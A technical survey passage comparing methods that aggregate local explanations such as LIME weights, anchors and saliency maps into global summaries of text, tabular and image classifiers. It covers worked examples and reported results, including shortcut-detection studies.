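$L_0$ is the error at the starting point. Seppäläinen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and use the same greedy procedure as SP-LIME. It has the same 63% guarantee, which for the error applies to the improvement over $L_0$.

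On many of the twelve tabular datasets tested, five local models imitated the black box on new rows about as well as all 500 did. Sometimes they did better, probably because the selection discards local models that fit only their own row. In a particle physics dataset, four local models were enough to show patterns that agreed with theory, such as that wider sprays of particles are more likely to come from gluons than from quarks. The method also needs far fewer queries than explaining every row, because a random sample of a few hundred local explanations usually contains a good set.

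But the coverage figure is somewhat inflated. A row counts as covered if any chosen model predicts the right output, and with several models, some will do so by coincidence. ExplainReduce also doesn't describe where each model applies. For a new row, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the nearest training row and use the model assigned to it, so a reader gets five short formulas but no simple rule for choosing among them. On the Adult income data, a single linear model for all rows approximated the black box better on new rows than the full set of local models did, although it was within the error limit for only about 60% of rows. One global model is worth trying before combining hundreds of local ones.

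Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, require every chosen local model to reach a minimum fidelity within a fixed distance of its own row. They use integer programming, instead of a greedy shortcut, to choose models that together cover as many rows as possible within that distance. On medical data with several classes, their sets agreed with the black box on 90% of the rows they covered, but covered only 40–50% of all rows. Existing global methods covered every row with 70% agreement. Across all rows, the global methods therefore matched the black box more often (70% against roughly 40%), so the local set is preferable only if a user would rather have no explanation than a wrong one.

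Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, skip the separate explanations altogether. GLEAMS queries the model at points spread evenly over the whole range of every column, then splits that space into boxes until a linear model fits well in each. Any new row falls into a box and gets that box's weights, without further queries, and the edges of the box show how far the explanation holds. The global importance of column $j$ is the average size of its weight over all boxes, in proportion to their volume $\mathcal{V}(R)$:

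$$I_j = \frac{1}{\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{X})}\sum_{R} \mathcal{V}(R)\,\bigl|\hat\beta_j^{R}\bigr|$$

Weighting by volume gives larger boxes more weight even if they contain no real data, such as a box for teenagers with decades of work experience. The results were mixed. One test scored how well each method's ranking of the columns matched their separately measured effects, with 1 as a perfect match. For a neural network on wine data, GLEAMS scored 0.77 within its boxes and LIME 0.51, but for one on house prices GLEAMS scored −0.19 and LIME 0.63. GLEAMS did worse on datasets with more columns, and it assumes that every column is continuous.

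### Why these methods need shared columns

Each of these methods depends on a column meaning the same thing in every input:

| Method | What it does with shared columns | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | adds up the weights in each column | a few explanations to read |
| MAME | subtracts one input's weights from another's, column by column | a tree of linear models |
| GLocalX | joins or cuts ranges of the same column | a short list of rules |
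| CFIRE | counts which columns are important together | boxes, one list per class |
| ExplainReduce | applies one row's model to another row | a few linear models |
| GLEAMS | splits the range of each column | one linear model per box |

These operations make sense for tables but not for photographs, whose superpixels are numbered arbitrarily. Pedreschi and colleagues recognised this in 2018 and suggested first using annotation software to turn each picture into a list of meaningful objects. Merging could then produce a rule that predicts "wolf" when there is a big white zone behind the animal, for example. The annotation would supply the missing columns, but the rules would then depend on the annotation software, which is a second black box.

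Text falls in between, because each word can have its own column, but the columns don't show which words have similar meanings. Suppose three film reviews have one important word each: "terrible" with a weight of −0.4, "awful" with −0.4, and "great" with +0.4. The distance MAME uses is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 0.57, both between the first two explanations and between the first and third.

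## What goes wrong when word scores are added up across documents?

Words recur across documents, unlike superpixels across images, so one can add up a word's weights over all the documents that contain it. But the total depends heavily on how common the word is, and the same word can have different effects in different documents.

### Common words against rare ones

Suppose LIME explains a model's predictions for 900 film reviews. Every review contains "the", which has no effect on the predictions, so its true weight is 0, but each estimate of that weight has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. "Superb" has a weight of 0.3 in each of 12 reviews, and an actor's name has a weight of 0.4 in a single review. Like SP-LIME, we take absolute values, so that a word counts whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

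| Word | Reviews | True weight | Sum of absolute weights | Average absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 900 | 0 | 14.4 | 0.016 |
| "superb" | 12 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| the actor's name | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, their average absolute size is $0.02\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.016, so the absolute sizes of 900 errors add up to about 14.4. The most common word therefore ranks first by sum, while the rarest ranks first by average. SP-LIME takes the square root of each sum, which doesn't change their order.

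The sum estimates how much a word matters over the whole collection, and without the noise it would rank "superb" first. The average estimates how strongly a word affects the model's output where it occurs, and the name does have the strongest effect. But we learn little about the model in general from a name that occurs in one review, and the top 20 words by average could all be such names.

Keeping the signs of the weights removes most of the noise. The signed total for "the" has a standard deviation of 0.6, well below the 3.6 for "superb". But suppose "not" has a weight of +0.3 in 50 reviews and −0.3 in 50 others. Its signed total is also zero, although the model relies on it in all 100 reviews. Telling "not" from "the" would require comparing how much each word's weights vary between reviews with how much they vary between repeated runs on the same review.

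### Testing the rules on two classifiers

In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) found that the choice of aggregation rule made a large difference. They point out that SP-LIME's importance score assumes that larger weights mean larger effects and that words matter more if they occur more often. The first assumption may fail when the weights come from different documents, because a weight's size also depends on how many words share the explanation and on the probability that the surrogate is fitted to.

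Averaging avoids the assumption about frequency but assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. "Orbit" might determine the label of a post about space and hardly matter in a post about hockey, and the hockey posts would then lower its average score.

Their third rule favours words whose importance is concentrated in one class. Let $I_j$ be SP-LIME's importance score for word $j$. The rule calculates this score separately for the documents that the model assigns to each class $c$, and rescales the results to shares $p_{cj}$ that sum to 1. It then measures how evenly the importance is spread with the entropy

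$$H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj} \log p_{cj},$$

which is zero if only one class has a share and largest if all the shares are equal. The final score is

$$I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j,$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropy of any word.

If the model classifies half of the 900 reviews as positive, "the" has the highest possible entropy and scores about 0. If "superb" occurs only in positive reviews, it keeps its full score of $\sqrt{3.6}$, or about 1.9, and the name gets 0.6. Most people would want this order. But "not" would also score 0 if it mattered equally in positive and negative reviews.

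To compare the rules, van der Linden and colleagues devised a measure called AOPC-global (AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve"). It removes words from each document in the order of the global ranking and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}}(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[f(x_i) - f\bigl(x_i^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

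Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is document $i$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.5, the value for that document at $K = 2$ is $(0 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3$, or about 0.23. A good ranking produces a curve that rises steeply from the start.

They tested the rules on two neural networks. One sorted 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into positive and negative, and the other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. On both, removing words by SP-LIME's score worked only slightly better than removing them at random, and its curve was no steeper at the start. Its top words for the newsgroup topics included common words and punctuation marks, as the example with "the" suggests.

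Both alternatives did clearly better. The average did slightly better than the entropy rule on the sentences, while the entropy rule led by a wider margin on the newsgroup posts. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that this is because a LIME explanation of a 20-topic model covers only the predicted topic, so a word that is decisive for one topic gets small weights in posts about the others.

However, this was an easy test for the average. AOPC-global removes words from every document, so a name at the top of the ranking does no harm in documents that don't contain it. The test also used the same documents as the ranking. If a word occurs in only one of them, its average is its LIME weight there, so for rare words the "global" ranking partly repeats the local explanation.

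### Counting anchors instead of adding weights

The average came last in a later comparison in Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld's *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. They count how often each single word is an anchor (keeping it is enough to preserve the predicted label) instead of adding up LIME weights.

Noise is a problem here too, since the method sometimes marks an irrelevant word as an anchor. Mor and colleagues therefore assume that each marked anchor is genuine only with probability $\alpha$. They treat genuine anchors as random draws from one distribution of words, and false anchors and all other words as draws from another. For a given class, let $A^+(w)$ be the number of times word $w$ is an anchor and $A^-(w)$ the number of times it isn't. Their estimate of how common $w$ is among genuine anchors is

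$$q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which makes the score twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. Take an invented collection with 1,000 anchors and 20,000 other words:

| Word | Times an anchor | Times not an anchor | Share of its occurrences that are anchors | Score $q$ |
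|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 20 | 880 | 0.02 | −0.004 |
| "superb" | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| the actor's name | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Counting anchors ranks "the" first, and taking the share ranks the name first. The new score ranks "superb" first. (A final smoothing step removes negative scores without changing the order.)

Mor and colleagues compared the rules on two sets of tweets labelled by sentiment and two sets of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or genuine. They used a stricter version of AOPC that removes only the 20 words on the global list and leaves a document unchanged if it contains none of them. A list of rare words changes very few documents, which probably explains much of why the average fell from first place on a two-class task to last.

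The two studies also define "average" differently. The 2019 formula divides by the number of documents in which a word's weight isn't zero, while the 2023 formula divides by all the word's occurrences. If a word occurs once in each of 50 documents, but only one LIME explanation lists it, with a weight of 0.2, the 2019 average is 0.2. Dividing by all 50 occurrences would give 0.004.

The new score did about as well on this measure as the square root of the anchor count and the entropy rule. Its word lists are stronger evidence in its favor. For genuine toy reviews, the square-root list included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was", while the list from the average included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The new score's list still contained "it", but also "disappointment", "broke", "waste" and "price". This improvement barely affects the measure, because a useless word takes up a place on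 the list but does no harm when removed.

Cost is a serious obstacle for any of these rules. Running the standard Anchors software on 10,000 documents took almost two days, and more efficient code cut this to just over an hour. Further changes made it up to 30 times faster:

- The program keeps a provisional list of the top words and skips any word that could no longer reach it, even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors.
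- The language model that fills in replacement words chooses from 50 candidates instead of 500.
- Each individual anchor needs less evidence, since errors matter less when one counts anchors over many documents.

About 80% of the words on the top-20 lists stayed the same. Accepting less evidence per anchor often improved the list.

Mor and colleagues also save time by ignoring stop words (very common words such as "the"). This removes "not" and "but", which were the top two words for genuine toy reviews when the researchers kept stop words in. They leave phrases to future work because there are so many candidates.

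### Negation and other combinations

Even a reliable score for "not" would reveal little, since the word's effect depends on the words around it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods such as LIME and SHAP give "never" and "fails" separate positive weights. In most other reviews "fails" probably counts against a film, so averaging its scores across reviews would mix opposite effects, as it would for the words in "not bad".

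SPEX adds terms for combinations of words to the surrogate. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to mask, so it can find the few important combinations without testing all of them. It can handle inputs of about 1,000 words, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of this kind. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score words one at a time.

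This helps with a single document more than with a collection. By Kang and colleagues' formula, a 1,000-word text needs tens of thousands of queries. Combinations also recur much less often than single words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs, most of which will appear in few documents or none, so an average over pairs would have a worse version of the rare-word problem.

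Some effects involve more than two words. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (2021) introduced T-EBAnO, which removes whole groups of words at once. Removing all the adjectives from one negative film review hardly affected the prediction, and neither did removing all the verbs (influence scores of 0.003 and 0.137, where 1 is the maximum). Removing both groups changed the prediction to positive, with a score of 0.915, which could not be predicted from their separate scores.

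For its global summary, T-EBAnO takes the most influential group of words in each document and adds the group's score to the total for each word in that group. It first reduces words to their dictionary forms, so that "movie" and "movies" count together. Across 400 film reviews, "movie", "film" and "story" came out as influential for both positive and negative predictions. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* attributes this to the way such words combine with others in context.

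But the scoring rule alone could produce the same result. In one example, the influential group consisted of "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie". Removing only the adjectives had just as large an effect, yet "movie" receives the same credit as "awful". T-EBAnO forms these groups from the network's inner layers, so it can't produce its global summary for a black box.

### One word in several contexts

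A word's effect can also depend on what the document is about. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, studied a model that labels Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic. The model often treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, and gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. But when they grouped the 487 test comments containing the word, they found clusters of non-toxic comments in which the important words also included "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT". A single score for "gay" would hide this difference, which matters to a developer correcting the model, who should add harmless examples unlike those in these clusters.

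Their method groups whole documents instead of adding up word scores. It represents each document as a list of weights, one per vocabulary word, sets all but the five largest to zero, and rescales the list to a fixed length. A standard clustering algorithm then groups documents with similar lists, which keeps together words that are important in the same documents.

This revealed a shortcut in a film-review model. Among 2,500 reviews that the model classified as negative, 245 contained a rating such as "3/10". One of five clusters had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms. Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in this cluster, which contained half of all the reviews with ratings. Grouping the same 2,500 reviews by the network's own summary of each text did not isolate the ones with ratings. A table of word totals might have listed "3" and "10" separately, so a reader could easily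 have missed that they came from ratings.

The other half of the rated reviews were scattered over the other clusters, mostly because their five most important words included at most one digit. Ebert and colleagues also note that the method ignores word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so the method can tell them apart only if the words' weights differ between the two. The paper used weights computed from the network's gradients. The clustering accepts any word weights, including LIME's, but their quality matters, since integrated gradients worked poorly for finding the ratings.

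### One concept in several words

Synonyms cause the opposite problem. Suppose the film reviews contain five words of praise, each with a weight of 0.3 in 12 reviews. Each word totals 3.6, far below the 14.4 for "the". Together they total 18, so praise would rank first if it were counted as a single concept.

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, add up the scores of related words. They first average each word's absolute Shapley values over the dataset to get a score $g_w$, then compute a score for each topic $t$:

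$$G_t = \sum_{w} P(t \mid w)\, g_w$$

$P(t \mid w)$ is the share of word $w$ that belongs to topic $t$. The shares come from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion, or from a statistical model that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents.

They used these topics to compare two language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, after training both on the same tasks. When the task was recognising fear in short comments, negative-emotion words accounted for 16% of DistilRoBERTa's total score and 7% of GPT-2's. For five-star restaurant reviews, the largest difference for any topic was only 1.2 percentage points, which might disappear if the models were retrained.

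Grouping words into topics creates a different frequency problem. Because each $g_w$ is an average, a word that occurs once can add as much to its topic as a word that occurs a thousand times, and a topic with many rare words can score highly. Havaldar and colleagues also offer a version that sums instead of averaging, but this again favours common words. Topics also group words that occur together, which needn't be synonyms. "Delicious" and "disgusting" could both belong to a topic about food, although they have opposite effects on a rating. Each word's topic shares are also fixed, so "cold" would belong to the same topics in "cold beer" and "cold staff".

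A model may also treat synonyms differently. Mor and colleagues added the sentence "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" to toy reviews labelled as spam, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 32%. With "unsatisfied" in place of "disappointed", it fell by 2%. In another test, on tweets about the coronavirus, adding advice to "support" others reduced accuracy by 62%, compared with 1% for advice to "back" others. The researchers wrote these sentences by hand around words that already ranked highly, so the examples don't show how common such differences are. But a single "dissatisfaction" score for "disappointed" and "unsatisfied" would have hidden the classifier's reliance on "disappointed". Grouping words by meaning assumes that the model groups them roughly as people do, and someone has to check this by swapping the words.

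### Concepts that no single word carries

For sarcasm, there may be no suitable words to group. In "Six hours at the gate. What a great start to the holiday", the sarcasm lies in the contrast between the delay and the praise, and removing either could make the message sound sincere. A local explanation might therefore give similar weights to "hours", "gate" and "great". Over many messages, the total for "great" would also include weights from sincere praise, and "gate" might never occur again.

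*A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) similarly argues that LIME and SHAP can give different words similar weights when the sarcasm depends on an analogy. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025), the best model was Llama-2-13b, which did slightly better than people on one test. Integrated gradients typically attributed its answers to uninformative parts of the text, such as line breaks and the marker that opens the input. This method uses the model's internals, so the result isn't direct evidence about LIME. But if local explanations highlight line breaks, adding up thousands of those explanations won't recover the concept of sarcasm.

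### Grouping words by what the writer is doing

One way to account for context is to keep a separate word list for each kind of context. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a classifier that decides whether a person or a chatbot wrote a customer's messages to a booking service. It sorts words by dialogue act, what the writer is doing, such as giving a travel date or the number of guests.

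A separate model identifies the acts in each message. A sentence encoder, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, then compares each word with a short description of each act and assigns the word to the acts it matches best. EMMM combines the word scores into one list per act. When a new message arrives, it looks up the lists for the acts in that message and adds them together.

Yuan and colleagues compared these lists with one global list, using the stricter AOPC measure from the anchor study. They tested hotel and travel conversations, messages classified as human and as machine-written, and two ways of scoring words. The lists based on dialogue acts did better in all eight combinations, with statistically significant differences. These lists also contained readable phrases. When a customer was describing travel plans, "any recommendations?" pointed to a chatbot and "my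 wife" to a person.

The comparison doesn't show that dialogue acts resolve the different meanings of a word. A list for messages about travel dates will contain words that people use when giving travel dates, so more of its words will occur in the message being explained than words from a global list. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scores were lower for human messages because people's wording varies more, so fewer of the top 20 words appear in any one message. Comparing the act-based lists with a global list restricted to words in the message would separate the effect of resolving meanings from the effect of listing more words that occur in the message.

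They also asked 13 people to compare EMMM's reports with plain lists of word and act scores for four messages. In 69% of the 52 answers, people preferred EMMM's report. But the reports also explained the predictions in ordinary sentences, so we can't tell from the survey how much the grouping contributed.

Dialogue acts suit booking conversations, for which researchers already have categories and labelled examples. Film reviews have no equivalent, so someone would have to devise categories, or ask a language model to propose them, before sorting the words.

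## Why can image regions from different pictures not simply be added up?

LIME divides each photograph into superpixels separately, so superpixel 17 may be a patch of snow in one photograph and a wolf's ear in the next. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the versions of LIME for text and tabular data don't have this step.

Suppose LIME explains the label "wolf" for two photographs, each cut into three superpixels:

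| | Superpixel 1 | Superpixel 2 | Superpixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.30 (snow) | 0.05 (fur) | 0 (sky) |
| Photograph B | 0.02 (tree) | 0.25 (snow) | 0.05 (ear) |
| **Column total** | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The first total mixes snow with a tree, and the second mixes fur with snow. The weights for snow add up to 0.55, but no column shows that total. SP-LIME would still run on this table and pick photographs, because its formula doesn't depend on what the columns mean.

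Even a single photograph can be divided into regions in different ways. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tried several superpixel algorithms on biological images and found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm. The regions selected with Quickshift, LIME's default, were the poorest match for those a human had marked as relevant.

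*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) uses LIME to work out what individual features inside a network respond to, but it handles text and images differently. For text, it averages each word's weight over all the sentences that contain the word. For images, it runs LIME separately on the pictures that activate the feature most strongly and does not combine the results, so the viewer has to notice what the highlighted patches have in common.

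### Matching patches by colour

The colour histograms that Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, but did not test, record how much of a patch has each colour. An invented example with three shades shows the difficulty:

| Patch | Dark | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh snow | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cloud | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Trampled snow | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wolf's fur | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

One can measure the colour overlap of two patches by taking, for each shade, the smaller of their two shares and adding these up. Fresh snow overlaps with cloud by 0.9 but with trampled snow by 0.3, and trampled snow overlaps with fur by 0.9. Matching by colour would therefore group fresh snow with cloud and trampled snow with fur, leaving no group for snow.

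### Properties that no patch contains

Better matching of regions across pictures can't help when a model relies on a property of the whole picture, such as the tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro".

The failure looks different depending on how LIME fills the removed patches. By default, it fills each patch with the patch's average colour, which is also sepia here, so the altered copies all remain sepia, the model's output hardly changes, and every weight is close to zero. If the user chooses a grey filling instead, about half of a typical copy turns grey. A model that requires at least 90% of the picture to be sepia would reject nearly every copy, and the weights would again be close to zero. With the same grey filling, if the model's probability equals the share of the picture that is sepia, each of 100 equal patches gets a weight of 0.01.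 These weights are a fair description of the model's behaviour, but they highlight the entire photograph evenly, so a viewer could not tell whether the reason was the tint, the blur or the age of the clothes.

The same applies to any method that combines patch weights. A thousand such explanations would all be blank or uniform maps, with nothing to match.

### NormLIME: one column per pixel

If the pictures are all aligned, one can skip the matching and treat each pixel position as a column. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, did this for handwritten digits. Their score for pixel $j$ is

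$$S_j = \frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{i \in E_j} \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $E_j$ is the set of images whose explanations give the pixel a nonzero weight. The fraction is the pixel's share of all the weight in that explanation. A weight of 0.4 counts as 0.32 if the absolute weights in the explanation add up to 0.5, but only as 0.08 if they add up to 2. This gives more credit to a pixel that dominates its explanation than to one that shares the credit with many others. To summarise a single class, such as the digit 3, Ahern and colleagues average only over the images that the model assigns to that class.

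Because the average covers only explanations that use the pixel, NormLIME can overrate rare pixels, just as averaging overrates rare words.

Ahern and colleagues tested the maps on Amazon Mechanical Turk with participants who had graduate degrees. Each of the 25 questions showed four maps for the same digit, and participants chose the one that best captured the digit's important characteristics in the model's representation. Five questions were attention checks. In the 83 surveys that passed, NormLIME received 939 votes and LIME 438. VarGrad and SmoothGrad, two methods based on the network's gradients, received 151 and 132.

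This is a clear preference, but participants could not see how the model worked, so they probably chose the map that looked most like the digit. The "LIME" maps also used a different score from the one in the 2016 paper. Ahern and colleagues describe SP-LIME's importance as an L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, whereas the original formula takes the square root of the sum of absolute weights. Under the original formula, a pixel with a weight of 1 in one image and a pixel with a weight of 0.1 in each of ten images both score 1, but under the L2 norm the second pixel scores only 0.32. The study therefore doesn't show how people would have judged maps made with the original score.

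In a second test, Ahern and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked lowest, retrained the network and measured the rise in error. With the rankings from NormLIME and a version of SHAP, they could remove half the pixels without raising the error, but about half of each picture is blank margin anyway. Once 60% or more of the pixels were gone, both SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. Because the network was new each time, the test measures which pixels help in recognising digits, and these may not be the ones that the original network used.

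The bigger limitation is that the pictures must line up. In a collection of centred digits, a pixel near the middle is blank in most zeros and inked in most eights, so it means nearly the same thing in every image. Photographs rarely line up like this. For ships, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* reports that individual heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, while their average highlights only the centre of the picture.

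Averaging by position does work on photographs if the important feature stays in one place. In the same study, the average heatmap for horses was brightest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the copyright tag was.

### InterpretDL: one column per cluster of patches

InterpretDL, an open-source library of explanation methods, adapts NormLIME to photographs by giving each kind of superpixel a column. It first runs LIME on every picture, then uses a separate, pretrained neural network to turn each superpixel into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. It assigns the superpixel to whichever of a fixed set of clusters has the centre nearest to this list. If superpixel 17 in one photograph and superpixel 4 in another both fall into cluster 212, their weights go into the same average.

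For cluster $k$ and class $y$, the score is

$$S_{k,y} = \frac{1}{|P_{k,y}|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P_{k,y}} \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_m |w_{im}|},$$

where $P_{k,y}$ contains every superpixel of cluster $k$ in the explanations for class $y$. This is the NormLIME formula with clusters in place of pixels. The method is still model-agnostic, but the second network now determines which patches count as the same. If that network cannot tell snow from white fur, neither can the summary.

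The output lists the clusters by number, without names, and gives each a score. A user would have to collect the patches in cluster 212 and look at them to find out what it contains.

A mixed cluster is hard to notice from its score, partly because squaring the weights removes their signs. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of snow patches with a weight of +0.3 for "wolf" and white fur patches with a weight of −0.3, and the absolute weights in each explanation add up to 1. Every patch contributes 0.09, so the cluster scores 0.09, the same as if it contained only snow. The library's text version avoids part of this problem by leaving out negative weights. Every superpixel also has to join a cluster, even if it resembles none of them, so unusual patches can end up in any cluster.

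Squaring also magnifies the effect of superpixel boundaries. In Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector example, a shape inside one superpixel gives it a weight of 1, while a shape shared by four superpixels gives each a weight of 0.125. If all other weights are zero, the formula turns these into scores of 1 and $0.125^2/0.5$, or about 0.03. An eightfold difference in weight becomes a 32-fold difference in score, although the model treats the shape identically in both pictures.

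InterpretDL mainly uses these averages to make individual explanations more stable, in a method called G-LIME (unrelated to Tan and colleagues' GLIME). LIME's ridge penalty pulls every weight towards zero, but InterpretDL can instead pull each superpixel's weight towards a value based on its cluster's average. The InterpretDL tutorial *LIME Variants part2* computes the averages from 2,000 ImageNet photographs with 3,000 samples each, which takes six million model outputs. It saves explanations for the five most probable classes of each photograph, an average of about ten for each of the 1,000 classes. Ten explanations are very little data for estimating how much dozens of kinds of patch matter to a class.

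In the tutorial, five runs on a photograph of a fish vary less with G-LIME than with LIME. *G–LIME* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also reports more stable and more accurate explanations. Some of the stability is automatic, because G-LIME pulls all runs towards the same values, which makes them agree even if those values are wrong.

### ACE: letting the model group the patches

Two patches that look different to a person may look alike to the model, or the reverse. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, therefore grouped patches by the explained model's own activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. Their method, ACE, doesn't use local explanations. It finds groups of patches first and measures their importance afterwards:

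1. It takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. It enlarges every segment to the size of a normal input, passes it through the network, and records the activations at a late layer.
3. It sorts the segments into 25 clusters and keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each. It then discards clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
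4. It scores each remaining cluster with TCAV, a method that measures how a concept affects a class. The score is the share of the class's images for which the prediction would become stronger if their activations moved slightly in the cluster's direction.

The second and fourth steps need the explained model's internals, so ACE is not model-agnostic. A separate network could do the grouping, as in InterpretDL, but the TCAV step would still need the explained model's internals. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023) compares clustering segments by the explained model's activations with clustering them by those of GoogLeNet, an existing image network.

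For Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, the most important cluster for "basketball" showed players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important but the asphalt under it was not. Removing the top five clusters from images the network had classified correctly made it misclassify more than 80% of them.

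People have to name ACE's clusters, and they don't always agree. In one test, 30 participants saw four segments from a cluster, along with the images they came from, and described them in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These answers are all reasonable, but a model that relies on faces would behave differently from one that relies on people if a photograph showed someone from behind.

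The clusters were coherent. When participants had to pick the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Part of this coherence comes from discarding most of the segments. Cutting 50 images into 145 segments each gives 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 can hold at most 1,000 of them.

That filtering is a serious drawback for finding shortcuts. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images. It also has two looser rules, one for clusters that cover more than a quarter of the images and one for clusters with more than 100 segments. The copyright tag on a fifth of the horse photographs would appear in about 10 of 50 images, too few for the first two rules. It would pass the third only if it filled more than ten segments in each of those images, so ACE would probably discard it.

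When a cluster mixes two things, the TCAV direction lies somewhere between them, so the score may describe neither. A person can see the mixture by looking at the segments. Ghorbani and colleagues found a few incoherent clusters, none of them among the five most important for any of the 100 classes they examined. They add that such a cluster isn't necessarily a mistake, since the network may treat things as similar that people consider different. If a wolf classifier responds to snow and pale ground in the same way, a cluster containing both would accurately reflect the model, even though a person would call it muddled.

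ACE can also split one concept into several. It found three clusters of ocean surface (wavy, calm and shiny), all with similarly high scores. Splitting doesn't lower TCAV scores, because each score is a share of images, not a share of a total divided among concepts. But duplicates can displace other concepts from a short list. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes the three surfaces. The choice of how many clusters to use is also partly subjective. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to ten per class instead of ACE's 25 and lets the user change the number.

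### SpRAy: grouping whole saliency maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, who found the copyright tag, compared entire heatmaps instead of matching patches. Their method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), groups images together if the same places in each influenced the model's prediction. They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the model's internals, but the grouping would also work with LIME's saliency maps.

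SpRAy first shrinks every heatmap to a grid of 20×20 numbers. It then links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Let $W$ be the table of links, where $W_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with each heatmap's number of links. The eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

indicate how many groups there are, because $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate group. Take four heatmaps in two linked pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joined the pairs, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the second value still points to two groups. (SpRAy uses a rescaled version of $L$, which works the same way.)

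For the horse photographs, this produced four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The other two showed the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the tag mattered by pasting it onto a photograph of a sports car, which the classifier then labelled a horse. Grouping the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, and neither did grouping the heatmaps of a neural network that didn't rely on it.

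A second discovery is better evidence for the method, because the researchers already knew about the tag from reading heatmaps by hand. The neural network required square inputs, so the software extended photographs by repeating the pixels along their edges. SpRAy isolated a group of aeroplane pictures for which the network relied on these added borders, which were usually plain blue sky. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes. Filling the borders in other ways lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and random noise lowered it most.

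A person still has to look through each group and name what its pictures share, which is a lot of work with hundreds of classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores how cleanly the heatmaps of each ImageNet class separate into groups, and these scores suggest which classes to inspect first.

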